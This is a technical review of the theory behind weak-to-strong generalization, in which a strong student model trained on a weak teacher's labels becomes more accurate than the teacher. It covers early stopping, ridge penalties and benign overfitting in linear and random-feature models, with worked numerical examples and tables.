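# Weak-to-strong gains: exact fitting of weak labels, benign overfitting and early stopping

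## Weak teachers, strong students and what it means to fit the labels

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model (the student) trains only on the answers of a weaker model (the teacher) and ends up more accurate than the teacher. This seems odd at first, because training pushes the student to agree with the teacher, even on its mistakes, and a student that agreed on every input would be exactly as accurate as the teacher.

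Several groups have proved that a strong student can outperform its weak teacher, mostly in simple settings such as linear regression, where the errors of both models can be calculated. Their proofs seem to conflict on whether training must stop early. In some, it must stop before the student has copied the teacher's mistakes, while in others the student fits every one of the teacher's labels exactly and still outperforms the teacher.

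### The two stages and the gain

Nearly all of this work uses the same procedure, which *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) describes most plainly. The teacher trains on n examples with true labels, meaning correct answers, perhaps with some random noise added. It then predicts the answers for m fresh inputs, and these predictions are called weak labels, or pseudolabels in many papers. The student trains on the m weak labels and never sees a true label.

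The test then compares both models' predictions on new inputs with the ground truth. Theoretical work usually measures squared error, scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1. L_T is the teacher's test error on this scale and L_S is the student's. The gain is L_T − L_S, and weak-to-strong generalization has occurred when the gain is positive.

A second measure, the performance gap recovered, divides the gain by the difference between the teacher's error and the ceiling, which is the error of the same student trained on true labels. If the teacher's error is 0.20, the student's is 0.08 and the ceiling is 0.04, the gain is 0.12 and the performance gap recovered is 0.12/0.16, or 75%. Theorists often divide by the teacher's error alone, which gives 60% here. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) note in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*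 that when the student beats its teacher, this shortcut can understate the fraction but not overstate it.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the measure and prompted the current interest in the subject with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and studied the problem by analogy, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used small models to label data for large ones, all from the GPT-4 family and spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. On 22 language-classification datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. Adding a term to the training loss that reinforced the student's own confident predictions, even where they contradicted the weak label, raised that to nearly 80%. Students recovered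 almost none of the gap on chess puzzles with the smallest teachers, and usually about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. These models are long out of date, and the results matter now mainly because theorists set out to explain them. The team also found that some students got worse as training went on, which started the argument over early stopping.

### Many models fit the same labels

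Interpolating a training set means fitting every label in it exactly. This does not determine which model training will produce, because for any data there are always models that match it perfectly and differ on everything else (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

Models that fit the same training labels exactly can make different predictions on new inputs. For example, a linear model with two weights multiplies each of an input's two features by the matching weight and adds the results. Suppose its only training example has features (2, 1) and label 5. The weights (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all fit this example exactly, but on a new input with features (0, 1) they predict 0, 5 and 1, respectively.

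The squared weights sum to 6.25, 25 and 5 respectively, and no exact fit has a sum below 5. So (2, 1) is the minimum-norm interpolator, meaning the linear model with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the labels exactly.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, finds this solution without any penalty on large weights. It reduces the training error in small steps, and for a linear model each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at (0, 0) and the only input is (2, 1), they always stay multiples of (2, 1). They move along that line until the prediction reaches 5, which happens when the weights are (2, 1). With many examples, weights that start at zero likewise stay in the span of the training inputs, and exactly one interpolator lies in that span, the one with minimum norm. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless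 Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives this proof in a few lines and explains the name "ridgeless". Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and its solution approaches the minimum-norm interpolator as that penalty shrinks to zero.

A preference that comes from the training procedure in this way, with no penalty in the loss, is called implicit regularization, and it depends on the procedure. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, point out that Adam, a widely used neural network optimizer, selects in various regimes the interpolator whose largest absolute weight is smallest. This is a different model from the one that plain gradient descent from zero selects. Most proofs about weak teachers assume that procedure or its endpoint, so their conclusions do not automatically carry over to networks trained in other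 ways.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Small weights alone do not make a model accurate. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that many explanations of deep learning appeal to "simplicity" at this point when they should give a theorem. For linear regression with noisy labels, there is a theorem, and it requires a condition on the data.

Features usually vary a lot along some eigendirections of their covariance and very little along others. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved that the minimum-norm interpolator can fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule when a few high-variance directions carry the signal and a very large number of low-variance ones are left over. This is called benign overfitting.

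Suppose there are n = 1,000 noisy labels, five directions with eigenvalue 1 that carry all the signal, and 100,000 directions with eigenvalue 0.0001 that carry none. An interpolator can reproduce the noise in each label by adding a small multiple of the weak part of each training input to its weights. The weak part of an input has a squared length of about 10 (100,000 times 0.0001), so a multiple equal to one tenth of the noise in that label shifts the prediction at that input by the full noise. But the weak parts of two different inputs are nearly perpendicular, with an inner product of around 0.03, so each of the 1,000 shifts changes the prediction at a fresh input by only about 0.1 × 0.03 of a typical noise value, with random sign. Together they add an error with about a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, or a hundredth of its variance, so the model repeats the noise at the training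 inputs but is almost unaffected by it elsewhere.

The theorem has the same form. Up to constant factors, noise with variance σ² adds σ²(k/n + n/R) to the test error. Here k is the smallest number of top directions to set aside so that the remaining eigenvalues sum to well over n times the largest of them. R is the effective number of remaining directions, defined as the square of the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of the squares. It equals the actual number when those eigenvalues are equal. In the example, k is 5 and R is 100,000, so the noise adds about (0.005 + 0.01)σ² = 0.015σ². The first term comes from noise that gets into the signal directions, and the second is the 0.01 calculated above. The sum of all the eigenvalues, 15 in this case, must also be small compared with n, or the fit distorts the signal.

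The result fails without a surplus of weak directions. If there are exactly as many directions as examples, all with the same variance, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of its own variance to the test error, however much data there is. The condition is also quite narrow in a standard setting where the features have infinitely many directions and the eigenvalues fall off like a power of their rank. Overfitting is then benign only when the eigenvalues fall off like 1/rank, with an extra logarithmic factor that keeps their sum finite. A much wider range of eigenvalues works when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the number of examples.

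Benign overfitting of ordinary noise suggests how a student could fit weak labels exactly and still generalize well, but it doesn't show that the student will. Bartlett and colleagues assume noise that averages to zero at any given input, and a teacher's mistakes don't. A teacher that gets one input wrong will get it wrong the same way again, and will probably make similar mistakes on similar inputs. Its mistakes are a function of the input, which a capable student can learn like any other function. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) requires a student that can represent its teacher perfectly, because the problem would be much easier if the teacher's errors were independent noise, which a student cannot represent.

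### Early stopping as a filter

Gradient descent converges to interpolation if it runs forever. Early stopping takes the model from an earlier point in training, and for linear regression there is an exact formula for what the model has learned by then.

Let v be the eigenvalue of one eigendirection, which is the variance of the features along it. Let a be the coefficient that a full fit would give in that direction and c the current coefficient. With very small steps, gradient descent changes c at the rate v(a − c). If c starts at zero, then c = a(1 − exp(−vt)), where t is training time, the number of steps times the step size. The model therefore takes a time of about 1/v to learn most of that direction, and a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as long.

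A ridge penalty gives a similar formula. Minimizing v(a − c)² + λc², where λ is the penalty size, gives c = a·v/(v + λ), so the fraction c/a is v/(v + λ). Early stopping and the ridge penalty both shrink weak directions more than strong ones. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, match the two by setting λ to roughly 1/t. The table does this for t = 10, and its last column shows the result of training a hundred times longer.

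| Eigenvalue v | Stopped at t = 10 | Ridge penalty 0.1 | Stopped at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 63% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 63% |

The ridge and early-stopping filters are almost identical in the weak directions, but ridge still shrinks the strongest direction by 9% when early stopping has already learned it completely. The difference in error is modest. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that the error of gradient descent's estimated weights at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with penalty 1/t. With both methods at their best settings and the error averaged over possible signals of a given size, the ratio is at most 1.22. However, Yao and colleagues note that once the target function is smooth enough, further smoothness no longer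 helps ridge but still helps early stopping.

With true labels, the reason to stop early is noise. Yao and colleagues compare two training paths that both start from zero. The first follows gradient descent on the whole distribution of inputs with noise-free answers, and it moves toward the true function. The second follows gradient descent on the actual sample, and in most cases it moves toward an overfit model. The two paths stay close for a while and then separate. Stopping too early leaves the model far from the true function, and stopping too late leaves it far from the first path, so the best time is in between. That time is later when there are more examples, because the two paths stay close for longer.

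With weak labels, the ideal path, which the student would follow if it had unlimited labels, leads to the teacher instead of the truth. More data keeps the student close to that path, but the gain at its endpoint is exactly zero, so collecting more weak labels does not remove the reason to stop early.

### Fitting the sample and fitting everywhere

"The student fits the weak labels" can mean two different things, and much of the dispute depends on which one a given proof is about.

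In the earlier model with two weights, a teacher with weights (3, −1) predicts 5 on the input (2, 1). A student trained on this one weak label by gradient descent from zero again ends up with weights (2, 1). It has zero training error, but it is a different model from the teacher. If the student also trains on a second weak label, for any input that is not a multiple of the first, the two equations in two unknowns have only one solution, and the student ends up with the teacher's weights, (3, −1).

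In the first case, the student can fit the finite sample exactly and still improve on the teacher, but whether it does depends on the true weights. Suppose the two features are independent with variance 1, so that a model's test error is the squared distance between its weights and the true ones. If the true weights are (2, 0.5), the student's error is 0.25 and the teacher's is 3.25. If the true weights are (3, −0.5), the student's error is 3.25 and the teacher's is 0.25.

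When teacher and student are linear models on the same p features, a minimum-norm student trained on m < p weak labels is the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of its m inputs. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe this student as lacking enough room to reproduce its teacher. Once m reaches p, the student is a copy of the teacher. A student with infinitely many features becomes a complete copy only in the population limit, the idealized case of unlimited weak labels, and only if it can represent the teacher. Burns and colleagues had noted in 2023 that, with infinite training data, simply fitting the weak labels should give perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered of zero.

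This partly explains how two groups could publish apparently opposite claims in the same year. Medvedev and colleagues call early stopping essential. Their student has unlimited weak labels and more than enough capacity to match its teacher, so fitting the labels fully means matching the teacher on every input. Wu and Sahai prove that a student that interpolates its weak labels, with no early stopping, can approach perfect accuracy even when its teacher is barely better than a coin flip. Their student has many more features than weak labels, so an exact fit requires it to agree with the teacher only on the training sample.

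Both can be right, but a real student has a finite, often large, number of weak labels and falls between the two cases. It is unclear whether such a student always needs something to keep it from copying its teacher. If it does, a stopping rule or a penalty might be necessary, or a limited supply of weak labels and a favourable spread of eigenvalues might be enough. The answer also bears on how long training can run before the gain disappears and how large the gain can be.

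## The case for holding the student back: early stopping and ridge penalties

A student that can represent its teacher becomes a copy of it when trained to convergence on unlimited weak labels. So to outperform the teacher, such a student needs early stopping or a penalty on large weights. Two groups have calculated when these methods help.

### A narrow teacher and a very wide student

Medvedev and colleagues study early stopping in random-feature networks, which have one hidden layer with random, fixed input weights. Training sets only the output weights, so it amounts to linear regression on random features. A network with more hidden units can approximate more functions, so wider networks are stronger.

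The teacher has few units but unlimited, noise-free true labels, and it reaches the lowest error its units allow, so all of its mistakes come from being narrow. The student has infinitely many units in the proofs, though the results carry over to a wide enough finite student. It starts from zero and trains on unlimited weak labels by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Because both networks draw their random units from the same distribution, the student has no pretraining or special knowledge of the task, and its only advantage is its size.

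### Where the teacher's mistakes are

The simplest version of the model has linear hidden units. Each input has d independent coordinates, a few with variance 1 and many with a small variance. Suppose the target is x₁, one of the high-variance coordinates. Each unit outputs a random mixture of all d coordinates, and the teacher has to combine its W units so that the x₁ parts add up and the other coordinates cancel. When the low-variance coordinates outnumber the units, the teacher can't cancel them all, and a little of each stays in its predictions.

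A rough calculation shows how much is left over. Let the teacher weight each unit in proportion to the amount of x₁ in it. Its output is then a·x₁ plus a residue with variance a²s, where s is the total variance of the low-variance coordinates divided by W. The error is (1 − a)² + a²s, which is smallest at a = 1/(1 + s), and this gives L_T = s/(1 + s). The part of the error that comes from x₁ is (1 − a)², which works out to exactly L_T². The rest, L_T(1 − L_T), is the residue. A teacher with an error of 0.10 thus loses 0.01 by making its x₁ coefficient slightly too small, and 0.09 through the residue. For a teacher with an error of 0.01, the residue is 99% of the total. (The calculation is accurate when the low-variance coordinates greatly outnumber the units.)

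Gradient flow separates these two parts. In a very wide student, the random mixtures average out, and training acts on each coordinate separately, at a speed equal to that coordinate's variance. The student therefore copies the teacher's x₁ coefficient quickly and the residue slowly. Stopping in between keeps out most of the residue, but the student still copies the teacher's small error in the x₁ coefficient.

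### A worked example

Take the teacher with an error of 0.10. The target has coefficient 1 in a direction with eigenvalue 1, and the teacher's coefficient there is 0.9. The residue contributes 0.09 and lies in directions with eigenvalue 0.01. By the early-stopping formula given earlier, the student's error at time t is

L_S(t) = (1 − 0.9(1 − exp(−t)))² + 0.09(1 − exp(−0.01t))².

| Training time t | Error from the target's direction | Error from the residue | L_S |
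|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1858 | 0.0000 | 0.1858 |
| 2 | 0.0492 | 0.0000 | 0.0492 |
| 7.5 | 0.0101 | 0.0005 | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 | 0.0130 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 500 | 0.0100 | 0.0888 | 0.0988 |

The student overtakes its teacher at about t = 1.4. Its error is lowest a little after t = 7, at about a ninth of the teacher's, and then only rises, because only the residue is left to learn. By t = 500 the gain has almost gone.

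A ridge penalty also works, but less well than early stopping. The best penalty, about 0.035, gives an error of 0.021, twice that of the best early-stopped student. As in the earlier table of the two filters, a penalty large enough to suppress the weak directions also shrinks the strong one, here by about 3%.

### What Medvedev and colleagues prove

For linear units, they prove that the student's error can be roughly the square of the teacher's. In their theorem, the target is a linear function of the first k coordinates, which have variance 1. The other d − k coordinates each have variance (d − k)^(−2/3), and the teacher has W = (d − k)^(2/3) units. If d is larger than k plus a constant times k³, and the student trains for a time proportional to log W, then L_S is at most about k·L_T², ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least 0.99. In this setting s is 1/√W, so by the rough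 calculation a teacher with 256 units has an error of about 0.059, and for k = 1 a student that stops at the right time has an error of about 0.0035. They also prove that no student of this kind can have an error below three quarters of L_T².

Both errors in this theorem shrink to zero as the networks grow. A variant keeps the teacher's error fixed as d increases and gives L_S ≤ 100·L_T². This bound guarantees a gain only when L_T is below 0.01, but the constant of 100 is very loose. The simulations below suggest that the true constant is close to 1.

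The theorem for ReLU units is weaker and harder to prove. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, and the eigendirections are spherical harmonics, which are functions on the sphere sorted by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions, degree 2 the purely quadratic patterns, and so on. Higher degrees have smaller eigenvalues (for ReLU, those of degrees 3, 5 and so on are zero), so the student learns simple patterns before complicated ones. The target must be an even polynomial of degree at most k, possibly plus a linear function. If the teacher's width W is at least about d^(2k) and the student trains for a time proportional to log W, then with probability at least 1 − 3/W the ratio L_S/L_T is at most about 1/√W, up to logarithms and a constant that depends on d and k. So as the teacher gets wider,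 the ratio goes to zero and the performance gap recovered goes to 100%. The required width is large even for modest d and k, since d^(2k) is about a million for d = 32 and k = 2.

Bounding the student's error by a power of the teacher's also requires knowing how quickly a teacher's error can fall as its width grows. For this, the proof relies on the Gaussian universality assumption, which says that replacing the spherical harmonics of a random input, which are not Gaussian, with Gaussian variables of the same variance leaves the expected test error unchanged. Numerical checks in many settings support the assumption, but Medvedev and colleagues don't prove it. Under this assumption, and for d above 200, L_T falls no faster than about 1/W^1.02. Then 1/√W is at most about L_T^0.49, and multiplying by L_T gives the theorem's final form, in which L_S is at most about L_T^1.49.

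They expected the true exponent to be higher. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) obtain an exponent of 2 for targets made of harmonics of a single degree, also under a universality assumption.

Behind both theorems is a more general bound, which holds for any teacher features, random or not. Let u be the smallest eigenvalue among the directions that carry the target, and v the largest eigenvalue among the directions that the student is supposed to leave alone. Let κ be a guaranteed share of the teacher's error that lies in those other directions. Then

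L_S ≤ (1 − (1 − v²t²)κ)·L_T + exp(−ut)/(2 − exp(−ut)).

The last term is the error from stopping before the student has learned the target, and v²t² is the error from training too long. Both are small only if t is long compared with 1/u and short compared with 1/v, which requires a gap in the eigenvalues. In the worked example u is 1, v is 0.01 and κ is 0.9. At t = 7.5 the bound is 0.0108, and the student's actual error is 0.0106.

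All of this depends on the assumption that none of the target lies in the low-eigenvalue directions, because the student can separate the teacher's mistakes from the truth only by eigenvalue. If 5% of the target's variance were in directions with eigenvalue 0.01, a student that stopped at t = 7.5 would miss nearly all of that 5%, however well the teacher had learned it. Whether real tasks satisfy this assumption is an empirical question that the theorems don't address.

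### The simulations

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks learning a linear target with 32 input dimensions, using a student with 16,384 units and teachers with 16 to 256 units. For each teacher width, they took the student's lowest error over all stopping times. They then fitted the curve L_S = 1.18·L_T^1.85, where L_S is the student's error and L_T is the teacher's. On this curve, a teacher with an error of 0.3 gives a student with an error of about 0.13. The exponent was 1.55 with 16 input dimensions and 1.90 with 64. They suspect that the student was too narrow in the 16-dimensional runs, and the difference between students with 8,192 and 16,384 units was larger when the teacher was more accurate, but they didn't have enough GPU memory to test a wider student.

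For linear units, no student had to be trained, because the formula for an infinitely wide student is exact. With teachers of 128 to 4,096 units, the fit was L_S = 1.12·L_T^2.03, very close to the quadratic law.

In both sets of simulations, the student's advantage over the teacher shrank with overtraining. When the ReLU student was trained to convergence, it reproduced the teacher and had the same error. This is good evidence that early stopping produces the advantage in this model. It is weaker evidence that early stopping would help in practice, because the fitted exponents use the best stopping time for each teacher, and finding that time requires true labels, which the student doesn't have.

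### A single pass over a finite set of labels

In practice, a student has a limited number of weak labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, so the number of examples sets the length of training. With N examples and a step size that starts at γ and halves at regular intervals, the student learns the directions with eigenvalues above about 2·ln N·log₂ N/(γN) and barely changes its weights along the rest. With 100,000 examples and an initial step size of 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.04.

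A student that makes one pass over its weak labels therefore filters out much of the teacher's noise below the cutoff, without anyone having to choose a stopping time. This is still early stopping, because adding weak labels at the same step size lowers the cutoff and lets more of the teacher's noise through, just as longer training would.

### Ridge penalties when all features are equally strong

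The student in the worked example gains because the target and the residue have different eigenvalues. If both had the same eigenvalue, the student would learn them at the same speed, and its error would fall steadily to 0.10 and never go lower, so early stopping would not help.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies this case with ridge penalties in place of early stopping. All p features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1. The true weights are random, with no preferred direction, and the n true labels have noise of variance σ². Teacher and student are both ridge regressions on the same p features, each with its own penalty, and n, m and p all grow in proportion. The teacher is weak because it is badly tuned, not because it is smaller or has worse features than the student.

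When the features are equally strong, a ridge penalty can help only by shrinking all the weights. This helps if the teacher's weights are too large, which happens when the teacher's own penalty was too small. The best penalty for the teacher is σ²p/n. Moniri and Hassani prove that if the teacher's penalty is at least that large, no ridge penalty on the student gives a gain.

When the teacher's penalty is exactly right and the true weights and the noise are both Gaussian, the teacher's ridge regression is the most accurate estimate possible from the n true labels. The weak labels contain no further information about the truth, so a student trained on them cannot do better. By contrast, the teacher model that Medvedev and colleagues studied was optimal only among the functions that its few units could produce, so a wider student could still beat it.

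If the teacher's penalty is too small, the result depends on how many weak labels the student has.

With more weak labels than parameters, every sufficiently small positive penalty on the student gives a gain. Suppose that p is 500, n is 2,000, σ² is 2.25 and the teacher has no penalty. The teacher's weights are then the true weights plus random errors, and L_T, leaving out the noise in the test labels, is 0.75. The best teacher penalty, 0.56, would have lowered L_T to 0.40. With unlimited weak labels and a penalty λ, the student learns the teacher's weights divided by 1 + λ, so if c is 1/(1 + λ), its error is (1 − c)² + 0.75c². This is below the teacher's error for every λ between 0 and 6, and lowest at λ = 0.75, where it is 0.43. That penalty removes most of the error caused by the teacher's missing penalty, but the student is still slightly worse than a teacher with the best penalty would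 have been.

When the student has fewer weak labels than parameters, the ridge penalty can be too small as well as too large to give a gain. Suppose the student has 500 parameters and about 417 weak labels. Without a penalty, it fits every label exactly and keeps only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the span of its 417 inputs. It loses a sixth of the true signal along with a sixth of the teacher's errors, so its error is 1/6 + (5/6) × 0.75, or 0.79, which is worse than the teacher's 0.75. Moniri and Hassani's formula for the student's error shows that penalties between roughly 0.011 and 3.8 give a gain, and the best one, about 0.5, lowers the error to 0.62.

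Such a range of penalties exists only if the teacher's penalty is far enough below its best value, and the gap must be larger when there are fewer weak labels. With σ² = 1 instead of 2.25, the teacher's error is 0.33. A student with more weak labels than parameters can still improve on that, but the student with 417 weak labels can't at any penalty, because losing a sixth of the signal adds more error than it can remove by shrinking the weights of a fairly good teacher.

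Moniri and Hassani found that their formulas closely matched simulations with 500 features, 2,000 true labels and either 2,000 or 416 weak labels, averaged over ten trials. They also found that the student's error can peak sharply where the teacher has as many parameters as true labels, which is where an unpenalized teacher does worst. Giving the teacher its best penalty removed the peak.

### Penalizing some directions less than others

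An ordinary ridge penalty applies equally to every direction. Moniri and Hassani also consider a student whose penalty almost exempts one direction, which they interpret as a direction the student learned in pretraining. Compared with an ordinary ridge penalty of the same size, this lowers the student's error by an amount proportional to ζ², where ζ is the correlation between that direction and the true weights.

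A student like this can outperform even a teacher with the best possible penalty. In simulations with such a teacher, Moniri and Hassani saw no gain at low correlations and a clear gain at high correlations. In the extreme case where ζ is 1 and the student has unlimited weak labels and a very large penalty, their formula gives a student error of exactly L_T², so a teacher with an error of 0.24 produces a student with an error of about 0.06. The error is squared for the same reason as in the random-feature model. The student keeps the teacher's coefficient in the direction of the truth, which is a little too small, and discards everything else.

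In the random-feature model the eigenvalues determine what the student discards, and here the shape of the penalty does. In both cases the student's inductive bias has to match the target. This assumption is easy to see with the weighted penalty, because someone has to supply the direction. Early stopping relies on it less visibly, since the student learns high-eigenvalue directions first and the target has to lie in them.

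### How much depends on the teacher's tuning

Neither analysis combines differing eigenvalues, finite data for both models and an imperfect teacher. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do so in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*. Teacher and student are both random-feature networks with ridge penalties, and the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients fall off as powers of their rank. They ask how fast each model's error shrinks as the number of true labels n grows.

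Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k² and the k-th squared coefficient of the target is 1/k³. A model that effectively fits the first K directions has an error of about 1/K² from the part of the target it misses and about K/n from label noise. The two balance when K is about n^(1/3), and the error is then about n^(−2/3), the fastest rate possible for targets of this kind. A teacher with too small a penalty might instead fit about n^0.9 directions. Its error is then mostly noise and shrinks only like n^(−0.1). With a million true labels, ignoring constants, its error is about 0.25, compared with about 0.0001 at the fastest rate.

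Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that a student trained only on this slow teacher's labels can reach the fast rate, given enough of those labels and a suitable width and penalty. This holds even when the teacher's error doesn't shrink at all as n grows. In this model, the student's error can shrink faster than the teacher's only if the student effectively fits fewer directions than the teacher does.

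They also prove that if the teacher is already well tuned, the student can't improve the rate. This agrees with Moniri and Hassani, but the result covers only rates, so the student could still beat the teacher by a constant factor. If the teacher's main problem is that it missed part of the target, rather than that it fitted noise, the student can achieve a faster rate in some cases but not all.

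The rates come from a formula that approximates the student's error. Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is accurate up to an additive term, which can be larger than the error itself when that error is very small. They conjecture a sharper version. The formula matched their simulations well, including on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images.

### Networks that learn their features

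The models so far have all been linear in their trained weights. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) extends the case for early stopping to a classification problem with convolutional networks, whose features change during training. When weak labels are abundant, there is a stopping time at which the student predicts the true label of every training example, including those the teacher mislabelled. A student that interpolated its weak labels would by definition get the mislabelled examples wrong, however well it did on new inputs.

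Moniri and Hassani also give a nonlinear example, in which the true function is the sum of an easy part and a hard part. The teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy part. The student has already learned the hard part in pretraining, and they prove that one step of gradient descent on the weak labels lets it learn the easy part and keep the hard part. They warn that much more training on the teacher's outputs could erase the hard part, which would be another reason to stop early, but their theorem covers only the single step.

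### How far the argument reaches

When weak labels are limited, early stopping is not always necessary. Zeinalpour and Najafi prove that a student trained to convergence with no penalty can still outperform its teacher when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range.

But a shortage of labels doesn't always help. In Moniri and Hassani's setting, where all the features are equally strong, a student with no penalty and fewer weak labels than parameters loses signal and teacher error in equal proportion. It outperforms its teacher only if L_T is above 1, meaning the teacher was worse than always predicting zero.

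## The case that an exact fit to weak labels can be harmless

When the features that predict the true labels are much stronger than the rest, an unpenalized student can fit every weak label, including the wrong ones, and still be far more accurate than its teacher on new inputs.

### A student that could copy its teacher

Wu and Sahai proved that an exact fit to weak labels can be harmless even when the teacher is barely more accurate than chance. Their task is binary classification. Each input has a very large number of independent Gaussian features, and the correct label is the sign of one of them. Both models have to learn from data which feature that is.

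The student has n^p features. Of these, n^r "favored" features have larger variance than the others and together hold a share n^(−q) of the total variance. If the total is scaled to n^p, each favored feature has an eigenvalue of about n^(p−q−r) and each ordinary feature has one of about 1. The true feature, whose sign is the label, is one of the favored ones.

The teacher has only some of the student's features, and its favored features stand out less than the student's. The teacher's exponents are p_T, q_T and r_T. The table shows an example with n = 1,000 true labels.

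| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Exponents (p, q, r) | (2, 1.4, 0.3) | (2.5, 1, 0.5) |
| Number of features | 1 million | 32 million |
| Favored features | 8 | 32 |
| Eigenvalue of a favored feature | 8 | 1,000 |
| Eigenvalue of an ordinary feature | 1 | 1 |

The teacher fits its n true labels and then labels m = n^u fresh inputs with a plain yes or no. The student fits those m weak labels. Both models are minimum-norm interpolators. (If the teacher passed on its numerical scores instead, only the constants would change.)

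Since every teacher feature is also a student feature, up to scale, the student could reproduce its teacher's rule exactly. The student can't find the favored features from the inputs alone. For the values of m in the theorem, principal component analysis, the standard method for finding directions of unusually high variance, fails to recover them.

### How the truth gets through

Let X be the matrix with one training input per row, and let ŷ be the list of weak labels. The minimum-norm interpolator has weights Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ŷ, where XXᵀ contains the inner products between training inputs. Call the number of student features d. The ordinary features add about d to the inner product of each input with itself, and almost nothing to the inner product of two different inputs. So

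XXᵀ ≈ FFᵀ + d·I,

where F contains only the favored features and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression on the favored features uses exactly this matrix, with a penalty of d in total, or d/m per example. The ordinary features let the student fit every label, and at the same time they act as a ridge penalty on everything it learns.

If the student in the table has 10,000 weak labels, d/m is about 3,200. Using this as λ in the ridge formula v/(v + λ), the student learns 1,000/4,200, or 24%, of the weak labels' dependence on a favored feature, but only 0.03% of their dependence on an ordinary one. Its predictions all shrink toward zero, which doesn't matter here because only their sign counts.

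On a new input, the student's prediction has the form S·x + C·g, where x is the true feature scaled to variance 1 and g is an independent Gaussian variable, also with variance 1. Wu and Sahai call S the survival, because it measures how much of the truth is left after two rounds of training, and C the contamination. The accuracy is then exactly

1/2 + arctan(S/C)/π.

A ratio of 0.1 gives 53%, a ratio of 1 gives 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. Most of the proof consists of estimating S and C for both models.

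We can do a rough version of that calculation for the example. The teacher's ratio is about 0.2, so the teacher is right 56% of the time, and its weak labels have a correlation of about 0.16 with the true feature. The student picks up 24% of that correlation, so S is about 0.038.

C has two sources. The first is the teacher's mistakes, which the student could learn because they are a consistent function of the input. But these mistakes come almost entirely from ordinary features, and the student picks up only 0.03% of those, which adds about 0.00025 to its predictions. The second is the slight chance correlation between the 10,000 labels and every feature, which adds about 0.022, nearly a hundred times as much. S/C is therefore about 1.7, and the student is right about 83% of the time.

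More weak labels help because S grows in proportion to m, while the chance part of C grows only like √m. This growth in S holds as long as the penalty d/m is well above the favored eigenvalue. The next table shows the same rough calculation for larger n, with the example's exponents and m = n^(4/3).

| True labels n | Weak labels m | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 56% | 83% |
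| 1 million | 100 million | 52% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.4% | 99% |

The teacher gets worse as n grows because the number of features it has to search grows faster than its number of true labels. The student improves because it has enough weak labels to make up for how little information each one carries about the true label.

When the penalty d/m is much larger than the favored eigenvalues, FFᵀ is small next to d·I and the student's weights are close to Xᵀŷ/d. This vector is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its weak label, and has the same direction as the first step of gradient descent from zero. So in this setting a student that trains until it fits every label learns nearly the same classifier as one that stops almost immediately, which largely explains why the exact fit is harmless.

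### The theorem

Wu and Sahai prove that as n grows, the student's accuracy tends to 100% if

u > q_T + r_T − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)),

and to 50% if u is below that value. The theorem requires q_T + r_T to be above 1, and it puts two upper limits on the number of weak labels: u must be below q + r and below (p + 1 + q + r − q_T − r_T)/2. A companion theorem adds that the teacher's own accuracy tends to 50% when p_T + 1 is less than 2(q_T + r_T).

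In the example, q + r is 1.5 and q_T + r_T is 1.7. Both terms in the minimum are 0.5, so the lower limit on u is 1.2. The upper limits are 1.5 and 1.65, and the smaller one applies. The teacher's condition holds, since 3 is less than 3.4. By the theorem, the student fails if m is below n^1.2 and succeeds if m is between n^1.2 and n^1.5. For n = 1,000, the range for success is about 4,000 to 32,000 weak labels.

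The upper limit of n^1.5 is roughly where the favored features become visible in the inputs alone and the problem gets easier, not where the student starts to fail. Wu and Sahai expect the student to become a copy of its teacher only with far more labels, once m is much larger than the number of features.

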